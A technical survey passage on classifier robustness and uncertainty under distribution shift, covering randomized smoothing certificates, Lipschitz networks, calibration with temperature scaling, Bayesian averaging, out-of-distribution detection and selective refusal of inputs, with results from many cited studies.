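Pixel values normally run from 0 to 1, so all possible images fit inside a ball of radius √d/2. Certification compares one class with all the others together, so c = 2 and the vanishing point is 1/√2, or about 0.707, for any number of pixels. A class whose region lies inside that ball therefore loses all its certificates above this noise level. Cohen and colleagues used values of σ up to 1, which is above this level. A real network may assign a class to inputs far outside the range of possible images. The region is then unbounded, and this result does not apply. Mohapatra and colleagues show that an unbounded region also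 shrinks if it fits inside a narrow enough cone, although it does not vanish. Smoothing does not move the flat boundary of a linear classifier, so its regions do not shrink.

They also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with noise and smoothed them at the same noise level. The table gives accuracy on the worst and best of the ten classes, and the mean certified radius calculated in two ways.

| σ | Worst class | Best class | Mean radius, correct predictions only | Mean radius, errors counted as zero |
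|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

In their example, accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1, while the mean radius over correct predictions kept rising. Choosing a classifier by mean radius alone would therefore select the worst one in the table.

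Without noise in training, the effect is much stronger. Smoothing at σ = 0.5 made one such CIFAR-10 classifier nearly constant. It had scored between 78% and 96% on every class before smoothing, but afterward it scored 0% on at least eight of the ten classes and 98% on one. Training with noise counteracts the shrinkage by expanding the regions of compact classes, but the two effects don't cancel exactly. At σ = 1, increasing the number of noisy copies of each training image to ten raised accuracy on the worst class from 22% to 28%, but increasing it to fifty lowered accuracy to 3%.

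### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 19% at radius 2, choosing the best σ for each radius. Later methods clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, before classifying it. One such method, from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), has the highest ImageNet figures in the table below.

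A fixed σ is still a compromise, because small noise limits the radius and large noise lowers accuracy. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use one smoothed network to choose σ for each image and a second to classify it. The certificate has to cover both steps, so its radius is the smaller of the distance within which the choice of σ stays the same and the distance within which the class does.

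Some researchers avoid noise and instead limit the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. If a two-class network has a Lipschitz constant of at most K and gives x a score of f(x), with the sign deciding the class, then the prediction cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/K of x. This guarantee is certain, whereas smoothing's holds with 99.9% confidence. It also takes only one run of the network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, while smoothing takes thousands. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to networks with two billion parameters.

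The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at different radii. Radius 0 means only that the prediction is correct.

| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion cleaning, σ = 0.5 (Sun and colleagues) | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion cleaning, σ = 1.0 (Sun and colleagues) | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| σ chosen for each image (Sun and colleagues) | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
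| *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing* | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% | 0% |
| Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | 41.0% | – | 22.4% | – | – |

The zeros at radius 2 come from the sampling limit. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image, which can certify a radius of at most about 3.2σ, or 1.6 at σ = 0.5. Choosing σ for each image beat an earlier adaptive method at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. At every radius in the table, one of the two fixed noise levels did better than choosing σ for each image, but choosing it lets a single system do reasonably well at all the radii.

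Lipschitz networks are further behind on ImageNet, but they do well on small images with small radii. Hu and colleagues' largest model has an ordinary accuracy of 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 55.8% at radius 0.42. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (May 2026) presented a third kind of method. It beat all its ImageNet competitors except those using diffusion models, and it ran 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion-based methods.

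### Images near no original input

These radii are much smaller than the changes that occur when a classifier moves to a new clinic. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Brightening all of them by 1% of the full scale moves the photograph by 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.9, which is more than any radius in the table and more than 100,000 samples could certify at σ = 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the brighter photograph, though the classifier may well label it correctly.

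*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, notes that smoothing's guarantees apply to additive perturbations, meaning amounts added to the input values. Turning a camera slightly or framing a lesion differently usually changes too many values to stay within a certified radius.

Certified accuracy on the old hospital's test set puts no lower limit on accuracy at the new clinic, because a new patient's photograph is not a slightly altered copy of any photograph in that set. The clinic can certify predictions on its own photographs, and each certificate will be valid. But if the prediction for a photograph is wrong, the certificate guarantees that the prediction will also be wrong for every slightly altered copy with the same correct diagnosis.

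### How much model error a prediction survives

Smoothing varies the input to a fixed model, whereas Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, vary the model and keep the input fixed. For each prediction, they calculate how wrong the model's learned probabilities could be before the predicted class would change. They call this robustness quantification, although it measures stability.

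Their argument for it is that the amount of uncertainty after a shift depends on how far Q is from P, which nobody can know without labelled data from Q. How much error a prediction can tolerate without changing depends only on the learned model, so it can be calculated without any data from Q. However, the calculation doesn't show whether the actual shift exceeds that amount.

The method needs a classifier that estimates P(x, y), the joint probability of an input and a label. Naive Bayes is the simplest example. It estimates how common each class is and how common each feature value is within each class, then multiplies these estimates as if the features were independent within a class. Neural image classifiers usually estimate only P(y | x), which is not enough for this method.

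Suppose that someone replaces a share ε of the learned distribution with any other distribution. The most damaging choice puts the whole share on this exact input paired with the runner-up class. Let Δ be the gap between the two largest joint probabilities for the input. The replacement shrinks the gap to (1 − ε)Δ and gives ε to the runner-up, so the two classes tie when (1 − ε)Δ = ε. Solving for ε gives the largest error that the prediction can survive:

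r = Δ / (1 + Δ)

A naive Bayes model that diagnoses patients from a short questionnaire might predict 90% "benign" and 10% "malignant" for two patients, even if one in ten patients gives the same answers as the first and only one in 10,000 gives the same answers as the second.

| | Common answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|
| P(x) | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| P(x, benign) | 0.09 | 0.00009 |
| P(x, malignant) | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
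| Δ | 0.08 | 0.00008 |
| r | 0.074 | 0.00008 |

Any uncertainty measure based on the model's 90% and 10% is the same for both patients. But replacing up to 7.4% of the distribution cannot change the prediction for the patient with common answers, while replacing less than 0.01% can change it for the patient with rare answers. The difference makes sense because the training data contains far fewer patients like the second.

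The formula can also rank predictions badly. Δ is P(x) multiplied by the gap between the two conditional probabilities, so a rare input always gets a low r, however easy it is to classify. If the model assigns 99.9% probability to its prediction for the patient with rare answers, r is 0.0001. If it assigns only 55% to its prediction for the patient with common answers, r is 0.0099, about 100 times higher.

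Detavernier and De Bock call this the global measure and also test a local one. The local measure separately changes the model's components, such as the frequency of each feature value within a class, and keeps the model's structure. It has no simple formula, so a computer has to search for the point where the prediction changes.

### The comparison on fourteen datasets

Detavernier and De Bock compared the two stability measures with six uncertainty measures on 14 public datasets, on subjects such as credit, heart disease and school results. Each dataset had 148 to 3,000 cases, and the researchers removed all continuous features. Three of the uncertainty measures come from a single model: one minus the top probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, and entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. The other three come from an ensemble of ten models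 and estimate total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

They scored each measure by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. Traub and colleagues found a flaw in this score, so small differences here warrant some caution.

With naive Bayes and no shift, the local measure was best on 6 of the 14 datasets, more than any single uncertainty measure, though an uncertainty measure was best on each of the other eight. With generative forests, which are related to random forests but estimate joint probabilities, the local measure was best on seven, sometimes by a large margin. On the dataset of pupils' mathematics results, it scored 0.962, compared with 0.938 for the best uncertainty measure and 0.777 for the plain top probability. It was clearly worse in other cases, such as a set of heart scans with naive Bayes, where it scored 0.892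 and the best uncertainty measure scored 0.951. The global measure was not best on any dataset with either model.

To create a shift, the researchers trained naive Bayes on only 50 cases and gave each feature value in the training data a 20% chance of changing to a different, randomly chosen value. They averaged the results over seven random samples. The local measure was now best on nine datasets, the global one on one, and an uncertainty measure on the remaining four. Some margins were narrow, such as 0.7685 against 0.7669 for heart disease.

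This supports their argument that stability becomes more useful when the model is further from the truth. But the rise from six wins to nine combines the effects of the shift and of having so little training data. The researchers plotted nine combinations of sample size and corruption for one dataset, on pupils' Portuguese results, and the stability measures' lead grew mainly with the corruption. The full table of results under shift covers only naive Bayes. Random changes to questionnaire answers are also a simpler kind of shift than a move between hospitals.

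### Combining stability and uncertainty

Detavernier and De Bock also combined the two kinds of measure by ranking the cases by uncertainty and by stability, then taking a weighted average of each case's two positions. They chose the weight separately for each dataset, using only the training data. To rank by uncertainty, they used the ensemble's aleatoric uncertainty for naive Bayes and its total uncertainty for generative forests.

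They report that the combination was best in most cases, but they count ties as wins. Many ties occurred because the chosen weight was 0 or 1, so the "combination" used only one of the two rankings. The table separates ties from improvements.

| Combination | Better than both parts | Tied with the better part | Worse than the better part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, local measure | 4 | 4 | 6 |
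| Naive Bayes, global measure | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Generative forests, local measure | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Generative forests, global measure | 1 | 9 | 4 |

The combination did better than both of its parts in 15 of 56 comparisons and worse than the better part in another 15. The largest improvement was about 1.5 percentage points, on a health survey where every measure did poorly.

The clearest gains came from combining naive Bayes with the global measure, which did badly alone. A likely reason is that r depends on how common an input is, which the model's conditional probabilities do not reflect. The two patients with 90% predictions differ in this way, so r can distinguish them even though their aleatoric uncertainty is the same. Detavernier and De Bock tested the combinations only on data without a shift, where, by their own argument, stability should help least.

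## Image classifiers on corrupted and unfamiliar pictures

A developer can change how confident a classifier is without changing any of its predictions. The usual way to do this is temperature scaling. Just before its final step, a neural network has one score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns these logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit z by the same positive number T:

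p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a skin classifier has logits of 4, 1 and 0 for three diagnoses.

| | Benign mole (logit 4) | Melanoma (logit 1) | Wart (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| T = 2 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The largest logit is still the largest after the division, so the prediction is "benign mole" at every temperature. Accuracy is therefore the same on P, Q and any other set of pictures, but calibration can change a lot. If 74% of the photographs with these logits show benign moles, the classifier is overconfident by 20 points at T = 1 and calibrated at T = 2.

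Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant T, usually changes the ranking of predictions by confidence only slightly. The ranking can change only with three or more classes, because T then affects a prediction with several weak competitors differently from one with a single strong competitor. For example, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the top probability from 0.91 to 0.69 for a photograph with logits of 3, 0 and 0, but from 0.90 to 0.75 for one with logits of 2.2, 0 and −10, so the two photographs swap places in the ranking.

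Developers choose T using labelled pictures held out of training, usually by minimising the negative log-likelihood. Those pictures come from P, so T suits the classifier's accuracy on P. If 94% of the old hospital's photographs with logits of 4, 1 and 0 show benign moles, the best T there is 1. If only 74% of such photographs do at the new clinic, the best T there is 2, but nobody can find that out without diagnosed photographs from the clinic.

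### Why calibration on P did not carry over

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of confidence methods under distribution shift. It compared the model's unadjusted top probability with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks trained from different random starting points, and stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight. It also tested dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer.

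Applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test pictures at five intensities gave 80 shifted versions of each test set. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, with every method tested. The table shows the calibration error for four of the methods. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the shifted versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
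|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain top probability | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly distorted pictures, but its calibration error rose steeply at higher levels of distortion. A single T can only correct the average gap between confidence and accuracy on P. Distortion usually lowers accuracy faster than it lowers confidence, so the gap returns while T stays fixed. In another test, on 37 million records of online advertisements, the researchers replaced some of the category values with random ones. Temperature scaling made calibration worse here, with a median calibration error of 0.113 against 0.097 for the plain top probability.

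An experiment with handwritten digits showed the difference between the two goals more clearly. When Ovadia and colleagues rotated the digits or moved them sideways, all the methods lost accuracy at about the same rate, but their Brier scores diverged. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered digits but the best Brier score on heavily altered ones, because it made far fewer confident mistakes.

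Variational inference was hard to train on larger problems, and ensembles did best on most of those problems. Ensembles also had the highest accuracy on distorted pictures, so one method can improve both robustness and uncertainty estimates. Size does not explain the ensembles' advantage, since doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its accuracy or calibration at medium and high distortion. An ensemble of five networks was enough for most of the gain.

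### Bayesian networks that lost accuracy

Variational inference is a rough approximation to Bayesian inference. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of its weights. The training data turn this into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. To classify a picture, one draws many networks from the posterior and averages their predictions. Where the data leave the weights uncertain, the networks' predictions should differ and their average should be less confident.

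In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues used a slow but far more accurate approximation to the posterior. They report that the resulting networks could be less accurate on shifted pictures than a single conventionally trained network.

This happens because the training pictures can leave some weights undetermined. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d. If pixel x_d is black (0) in every training picture, then w_dx_d is 0 whatever w_d is. The pictures contain no information about w_d, so its posterior equals its prior. Ordinary training usually includes a small penalty on large weights. No training picture offsets the penalty on w_d, so w_d shrinks to 0 and the network ignores that pixel. But the Bayesian average includes networks with every value of w_d that the prior allows.

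On P this makes no difference, because the pixel is always black. Suppose a camera at the new clinic adds noise, so that 100 pixels that were always black have a value of 0.5. If the prior for each weight has a standard deviation of 1, the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √100 = 5 to the sum, which may be more than the lesion contributes. Later layers transform this amount nonlinearly, so averaging many networks does not simply cancel it.

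This can also happen with pixels that are not black. If two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training picture, the pictures determine only the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂. The difference between the weights comes from the prior, and it affects predictions once noise makes the pixels unequal. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often nearly equal, so the problem can arise with many kinds of noise.

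The posterior correctly reflects that the training pictures leave those weights open. The ordinary network is more accurate because the penalty builds in an assumption that the data don't support, that pixels without information in training can be ignored later. Many approximations to Bayesian inference that need less computation start from ordinary training, so they avoid the problem for the same reason. Izmailov and colleagues proposed priors that keep weights small in the directions in which the training pictures do not vary, and these made the Bayesian networks more robust to many shifts.

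### Newer architectures and the 2025 tests

The strongest objection to separating the two goals comes from later, larger networks than those in the 2019 comparison. Earlier research had suggested that calibration worsened as networks became larger and more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that this no longer held in general. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not use the sliding filters (convolutions) of older networks, were accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet. They also lost calibration more slowly as distortion increased.

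Under distribution shift, more accurate models tended to be better calibrated. Within most model families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on clean pictures but better calibrated on heavily distorted ones, where they were also more accurate. The models with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best combinations on new photographs, drawings and deliberately difficult pictures. For some families, a power law related the error rate to the calibration error across model sizes and test sets.

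Minderer and colleagues also asked which model a developer should choose when one is more accurate and the other is better calibrated. They compared two sizes of BiT, a family of convolutional networks, as selective classifiers, with a fixed penalty for each rejected image and a higher one for each error. The larger network's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, but its calibration error was 0.009 higher. It had the lower total penalty at every rejection rate up to 70%, so under these penalties the developer should choose the more accurate model.

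*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested whether the trend had continued by comparing three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones, including a vision transformer. On ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |
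| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |

ConvNeXt and the other newer networks were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. On ImageNetV2, where accuracy fell, their calibration error also fell, by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' calibration error rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

This improvement is partly accidental, and Minderer and colleagues had warned of the effect four years earlier. One model family in their study was underconfident on P, and its calibration also seemed to improve under shift. Shift tends to make confidence too high relative to accuracy, which cancels some of the original underconfidence. When they corrected the family's average confidence with temperature scaling, its calibration error rose with distortion, as it did for the other families. Hekler and colleagues explain their result by the same cancellation.

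Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 86% and a mean confidence of 77% on P, and an accuracy of 74% and a mean confidence of 71% on Q. A developer uses data from P to raise confidence by 9 points, which closes the gap on P. If confidence on Q rises by the same amount, it becomes 80%, which is 6 points above accuracy and doubles the original 3-point gap. Temperature scaling had a similar effect on EVA at the two highest levels of distortion, where it raised calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034. After correction, the newer networks as a group still had lower calibration errors than the older ones, including under severe shifts.

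The ImageNet pattern did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the networks on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, retinal scans and skin lesions. The two with convolutions, ConvNeXt and an older ResNet, were the most accurate and the best calibrated. When the researchers distorted the skin pictures, calibration error rose with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt. They conclude that the newer networks behaved unusually on ImageNet because of how developers had trained them, particularly on huge collections of similar pictures, rather than because of their architecture.

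In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied real shifts instead of artificial distortions. They trained 420 models for eight tasks, which included reading mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains and pictures from wildlife cameras in new places. Some of their evidence supports Minderer and colleagues. Classifiers that started from foundation models, which are networks already trained on very large general datasets, were better calibrated on Q than classifiers trained from scratch, and also performed better. Ensembles improved both calibration and performance.

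Their most surprising result came from adding photographs of textures, such as fabrics or surfaces, to the labelled pictures used for choosing T, about one texture for every ten ordinary pictures. Although the textures were unrelated to the tasks, adding them gave single models the best calibration under shift on all eight. Temperature scaling cannot change a predicted label, so this improvement came with no change in accuracy. On several tasks, adding textures also made calibration worse on P, and for ensembles it often made calibration worse on Q too.

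Changes to training had a similar effect. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%, with a penalty on very concentrated predictions. Without any later correction, the combination gave the lowest calibration error under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of them, which involved familiar categories made up of unfamiliar subtypes, the error was half that of ordinary training. Balanced accuracy was about the same.

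### What a correlation between models can show

The correlation that Minderer and colleagues found is useful for choosing a model, but it was measured across different models and test sets, so it doesn't show that improving accuracy improves calibration, or the reverse. They trained versions of one BiT network on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million pictures before adapting each to ImageNet. Training on more pictures raised accuracy, but the calibration error after temperature scaling hardly changed (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185). Training another BiT network for longer lowered its error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its calibration error from 0.019 to 0.028.

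Some of the correlation between accuracy and calibration error also comes from how they are defined. The base-rate forecaster is always 95% confident in "benign", so at clinics where cancer is more common, each point of accuracy it loses adds a point of calibration error. The two are perfectly correlated across those clinics even though the forecaster's confidence never changes. Minderer and colleagues give a related reason to expect a correlation, which is that random noise in a model's scores worsens both accuracy and calibration.

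The sign of the correlation can even depend on the number of bins used to compute the calibration error. Each bin contains a limited number of predictions, so chance differences between accuracy and confidence inflate the estimate, and they inflate it more for less accurate models. Minderer and colleagues could make the calibration error of BiT networks on ImageNet either rise or fall with the error rate by changing the number of bins. They found that rankings were much more stable when they considered accuracy and calibration together.

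Better calibration can still improve accuracy when a developer combines several models. Suppose that, of two possible diagnoses, one model assigns 99% to the wrong one and another assigns 90% to the right one. Their average for the right diagnosis is (1% + 90%) / 2 = 45.5%, so the combination is wrong. If the first model is overconfident on P and the best temperature for it is 3, its 99% becomes 82%. The average for the right diagnosis is then (18% + 90%) / 2 = 54%, so the combination is right.

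In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) combined pairs of models on eleven datasets with natural shifts. One model in each pair had ordinary training. The other had training meant to make it robust, for example by discouraging it from relying on features that are useful only on the training distribution. The researchers calibrated both models on the training distribution and averaged their probabilities.

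| | Accuracy on P | Accuracy on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated average | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The average beat both models on both distributions, although the separate models were usually still badly calibrated on Q. Averaging still helped because neither model was so much more overconfident than the other that it decided every case. However, if a feature that indicated one class on P indicates the opposite class on Q, the ordinary model is systematically wrong, and the accuracy of the average lies between those of the two models. The researchers confirmed this limit on three artificial shifts.

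### Noisy cats and objects of no known class

In all these tests, the correct label was still on the classifier's list. But a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats, might also receive a picture of a house number. A noisy picture of a cat and a picture of a house number both differ from the training pictures. The classifier should still label the noisy cat "cat", but it should indicate uncertainty about the house number because none of its labels is correct. Researchers call the arrival of new classes semantic shift, to distinguish it from covariate shift.

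A classifier's confidence is a poor way to detect inputs from classes it wasn't trained on. Most of the digit classifiers that Ovadia and colleagues trained were highly confident about pictures of letters. They also trained classifiers to identify ten groups of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on sequences from those groups mixed with sequences from sixty others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

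A common remedy is to include unrelated pictures, called outliers, in training. For each outlier, the network should spread its probability evenly over the K classes. Training therefore minimises the usual loss on labelled pictures plus λ times a penalty on outliers:

L_reg = −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k

The penalty is smallest, at log K, when every class has a probability of 1/K. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. After training, a detector treats any picture whose highest class probability is low as unfamiliar.

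Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found that this kind of training can damage accuracy on noisy pictures of known classes. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, with a large collection of small ImageNet pictures as outliers. The last column is the share of unfamiliar pictures that the detector accepts when its cut-off is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

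| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Unfamiliar pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 96.11% | 87.35% | 41.96% |
| Even probabilities on outliers | 96.04% | 72.57% | 6.63% |
| Energy penalty on outliers | 96.10% | 79.03% | 3.61% |
| POEM | 94.32% | 78.89% | 3.32% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 96.02% | 88.01% | 5.89% |

Training for even probabilities greatly improved detection but lowered accuracy on noisy pictures by almost 15 points. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed, so a developer who tested only on those would not have noticed the loss.

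The energy penalty lowers the logits for outliers without explicitly requiring equal probabilities across classes. Zhang and colleagues argue that the probabilities still end up roughly equal, because each training step lowers the largest logits most. POEM is a more elaborate energy-based detector.

Their theory explains the conflict for detectors based on the top probability. Let Q consist of noisy pictures of known classes and U of unfamiliar objects. They prove a lower limit on the average cross-entropy loss on Q:

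loss on Q ≥ C − √2 · √(E_U[L_reg] − log K) − 2d(Q, U)

C is a constant that depends on the two distributions and the family of networks. d(Q, U) measures how differently networks in the family can behave on the two kinds of picture. It is the largest value, over all pairs of networks, of how much their predictions differ on Q minus how much they differ on U. As the detector improves, E_U[L_reg] approaches log K, the square-root term shrinks to 0, and the lower limit on the loss rises. So if a network can't treat the two kinds of picture very differently, lowering its confidence on unfamiliar objects also lowers its confidence on noisy pictures of cats.

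The conclusion depends on d being small. If a network can easily distinguish noisy pictures of known classes from unfamiliar objects, d is large and the limit may be below zero, in which case the theorem rules nothing out. Zhang and colleagues reply that unfamiliar objects are so varied that some will always resemble such pictures.

The theorem also concerns loss, not accuracy, so the evidence that accuracy falls comes from the experiments. With ten classes, a network that assigns 11% to "cat" and about 9.9% to each of the others has a loss close to that of an even guess, but it still classifies a picture of a cat correctly. Temperature scaling with a very large T would produce such probabilities without reducing accuracy.

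In those experiments, the increase in errors on noisy pictures depended on the strength of the penalty, λ. In a separate test with even probabilities, raising λ from 0 to 0.0005 reduced the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted from 35.15% to 8.36% but raised the error rate on noisy pictures from 9.55% to 13.58%. Raising λ another thousandfold, to 0.5, reduced the share only to 5.60% and raised the error rate to 18.53%. The energy penalty added fewer errors at low strengths. At λ = 0.001, it reduced the share accepted from 20.57% to 13.54% and added less than one error per hundred noisy pictures.

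The losses nearly disappeared on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy on noisy pictures was 74.84% without outlier training. No detector trained with outliers lost more than about 1.5 points, and two gained slightly. But outlier training also did little for detection there. The best of the earlier methods failed to flag 51.71% of unfamiliar pictures, compared with 51.94% for the energy score computed from a network trained without outliers. The evidence for a large conflict therefore comes from small pictures, on which outlier training also improved detection much more.

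### Giving novelty its own number

Zhang and colleagues propose using a separate number for each task. Their network gives a probability for each class and also a measure of how certain those probabilities are. It does both with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The network produces a positive number α_k for each class, and the probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum of all the α values. With three classes, the values (90, 5, 5) and (18, 1, 1) both give the first class a probability of 90%, but the smaller values spread the distribution more widely around 90%. The method uses this spread to measure novelty.

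The method takes a trained classifier and continues training it with outliers. One part of the loss increases the spread on outliers, while another keeps the class probabilities close to what they were before, so the training does not push the network to become less decisive about noisy pictures of cats. The method kept accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures at 88.01% and let through 5.89% of unfamiliar ones. On the ImageNet subset, it had the highest accuracy on noisy pictures (75.59%) and let through the fewest unfamiliar ones, though that was still about half of them (49.14%).

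When the researchers required the other methods to keep the probabilities unchanged too, the results fitted their explanation. With the energy penalty, accuracy on noisy pictures recovered from 79.03% to 87.45%, while the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted rose from 3.61% to 6.17%. With the penalty for uneven probabilities, accuracy recovered to 87.41%, but the share accepted rose from 6.63% to 29.56%. That penalty works only by changing the probabilities, so it can do little when they must stay the same.

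With this remedy, the classifier may still give a picture of a house number a 90% probability of being a cat, and anyone who reads only that ordinary confidence will miss the warning, which appears only in the spread. The method also needs a collection of outliers, and its main tests of robustness used only random noise. No independent test of it seems to have appeared, but others have since examined the conflict. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that training a ResNet-18 with outliers improved detection for most collections of unfamiliar objects but reduced accuracy under covariate shift. The shifted data included 15 kinds of distortion and two other collections of photographs, so the conflict is not limited to random noise.

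Training for higher accuracy can also harm detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared classifiers trained in different ways and found that detection of unfamiliar classes improved as accuracy on P rose, then got worse among the most accurate classifiers. Some techniques that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two pictures, made the internal representations of familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlap more. This pattern is an average over many detectors, which varied a great deal.

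Researchers disagree about whether a detector should ever reject a picture of a known class. Some hold that a model should learn to classify every covariate-shifted input, so detectors should look only for new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues against this because covariate shifts range from harmless distortions to artefacts that make the task impossible. A skin classifier should still recognise a melanoma in a slightly blurred photograph. If a surgeon's ink mark covers most of the lesion, the correct diagnosis is the same, but the photograph may no longer contain enough information to make it.

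*TrustLoRA* (2025) avoids this boundary by requiring the model to accept its correct predictions and reject both its errors on known classes and any object from an unknown class. Jaeger and colleagues objected on similar grounds to giving detectors credit for rejecting correct answers. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, correct predictions became steadily harder to separate from wrong ones as distortion increased, and distorted pictures of known classes were also harder to tell from pictures of unknown classes.

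## Rejectron: a classifier that may refuse to answer

Suppose developers test a newly trained skin classifier on 10,000 fresh photographs from the old hospital, and it gets 500 wrong. Its measured error is 5%, but its true error rate on P could be somewhat higher if the sample happened to be easy. Hoeffding's inequality limits how much higher. For n independent test examples,

Pr[true error ≥ measured error + t] ≤ exp(−2nt²)

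With n = 10,000, the right-hand side equals 5% when t = √(ln 20 / 20,000) ≈ 0.012. The developers can therefore be 95% confident that the true error is at most about 6.2%.

This guarantee holds for any classifier and any P, as long as the photographs are independent draws from P and the developers did not use them to train or choose the classifier. It limits the number of errors but doesn't identify which predictions are wrong.

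The guarantee no longer holds when Q gives more weight to the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose the classifier misclassifies every lesion under a tattoo and no others, and that these lesions make up 5% of cases at the hospital but 60% at a clinic next to a tattoo-removal studio. Its error rate is then 5% at the hospital and 60% at the clinic. An attacker who finds one misclassified photograph and submits it repeatedly can raise the error rate to 100%.

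If no input is more than Λ times as common under Q as under P, the error on Q is at most Λ times the error on P. With Λ = 2, the 6.2% becomes 12.4%. Once Λ exceeds about 16, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. If Q includes inputs that never occur under P, no value of Λ is large enough.

### Refusing inputs that Q makes much more common

If someone knew P and could predict Q, a conservative rule would restore the guarantee. The classifier would answer on input x with probability

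π(x) = min(1, Λ · P(x) / Q(x))

and refuse otherwise. With Λ = 5, it always answers on inputs up to five times as common under Q as under P. It answers one time in ten on an input that is 50 times as common, and never on an input that P excludes. The answered share of Q at any input is then at most 5P(x). If the error on P is at most 1%, wrong answers make up at most 5% of inputs from Q, even if the errors fall on exactly the inputs that Q favours most.

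A larger Λ means fewer refusals but possibly more errors. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of k, the expected loss is at most Λ times the error on P, plus k times the rejection rate on Q. The developer can choose the Λ that minimizes this sum.

But nobody knows P(x) and Q(x) for photographs, and samples may not reveal them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that even telling two identical distributions from two that don't overlap can take about √N examples, where N is the number of possible inputs. With fewer examples, hardly any input appears twice in either case, so the samples look alike. For images of only 100 black or white pixels, N is 2¹⁰⁰ and √N is about 10¹⁵.

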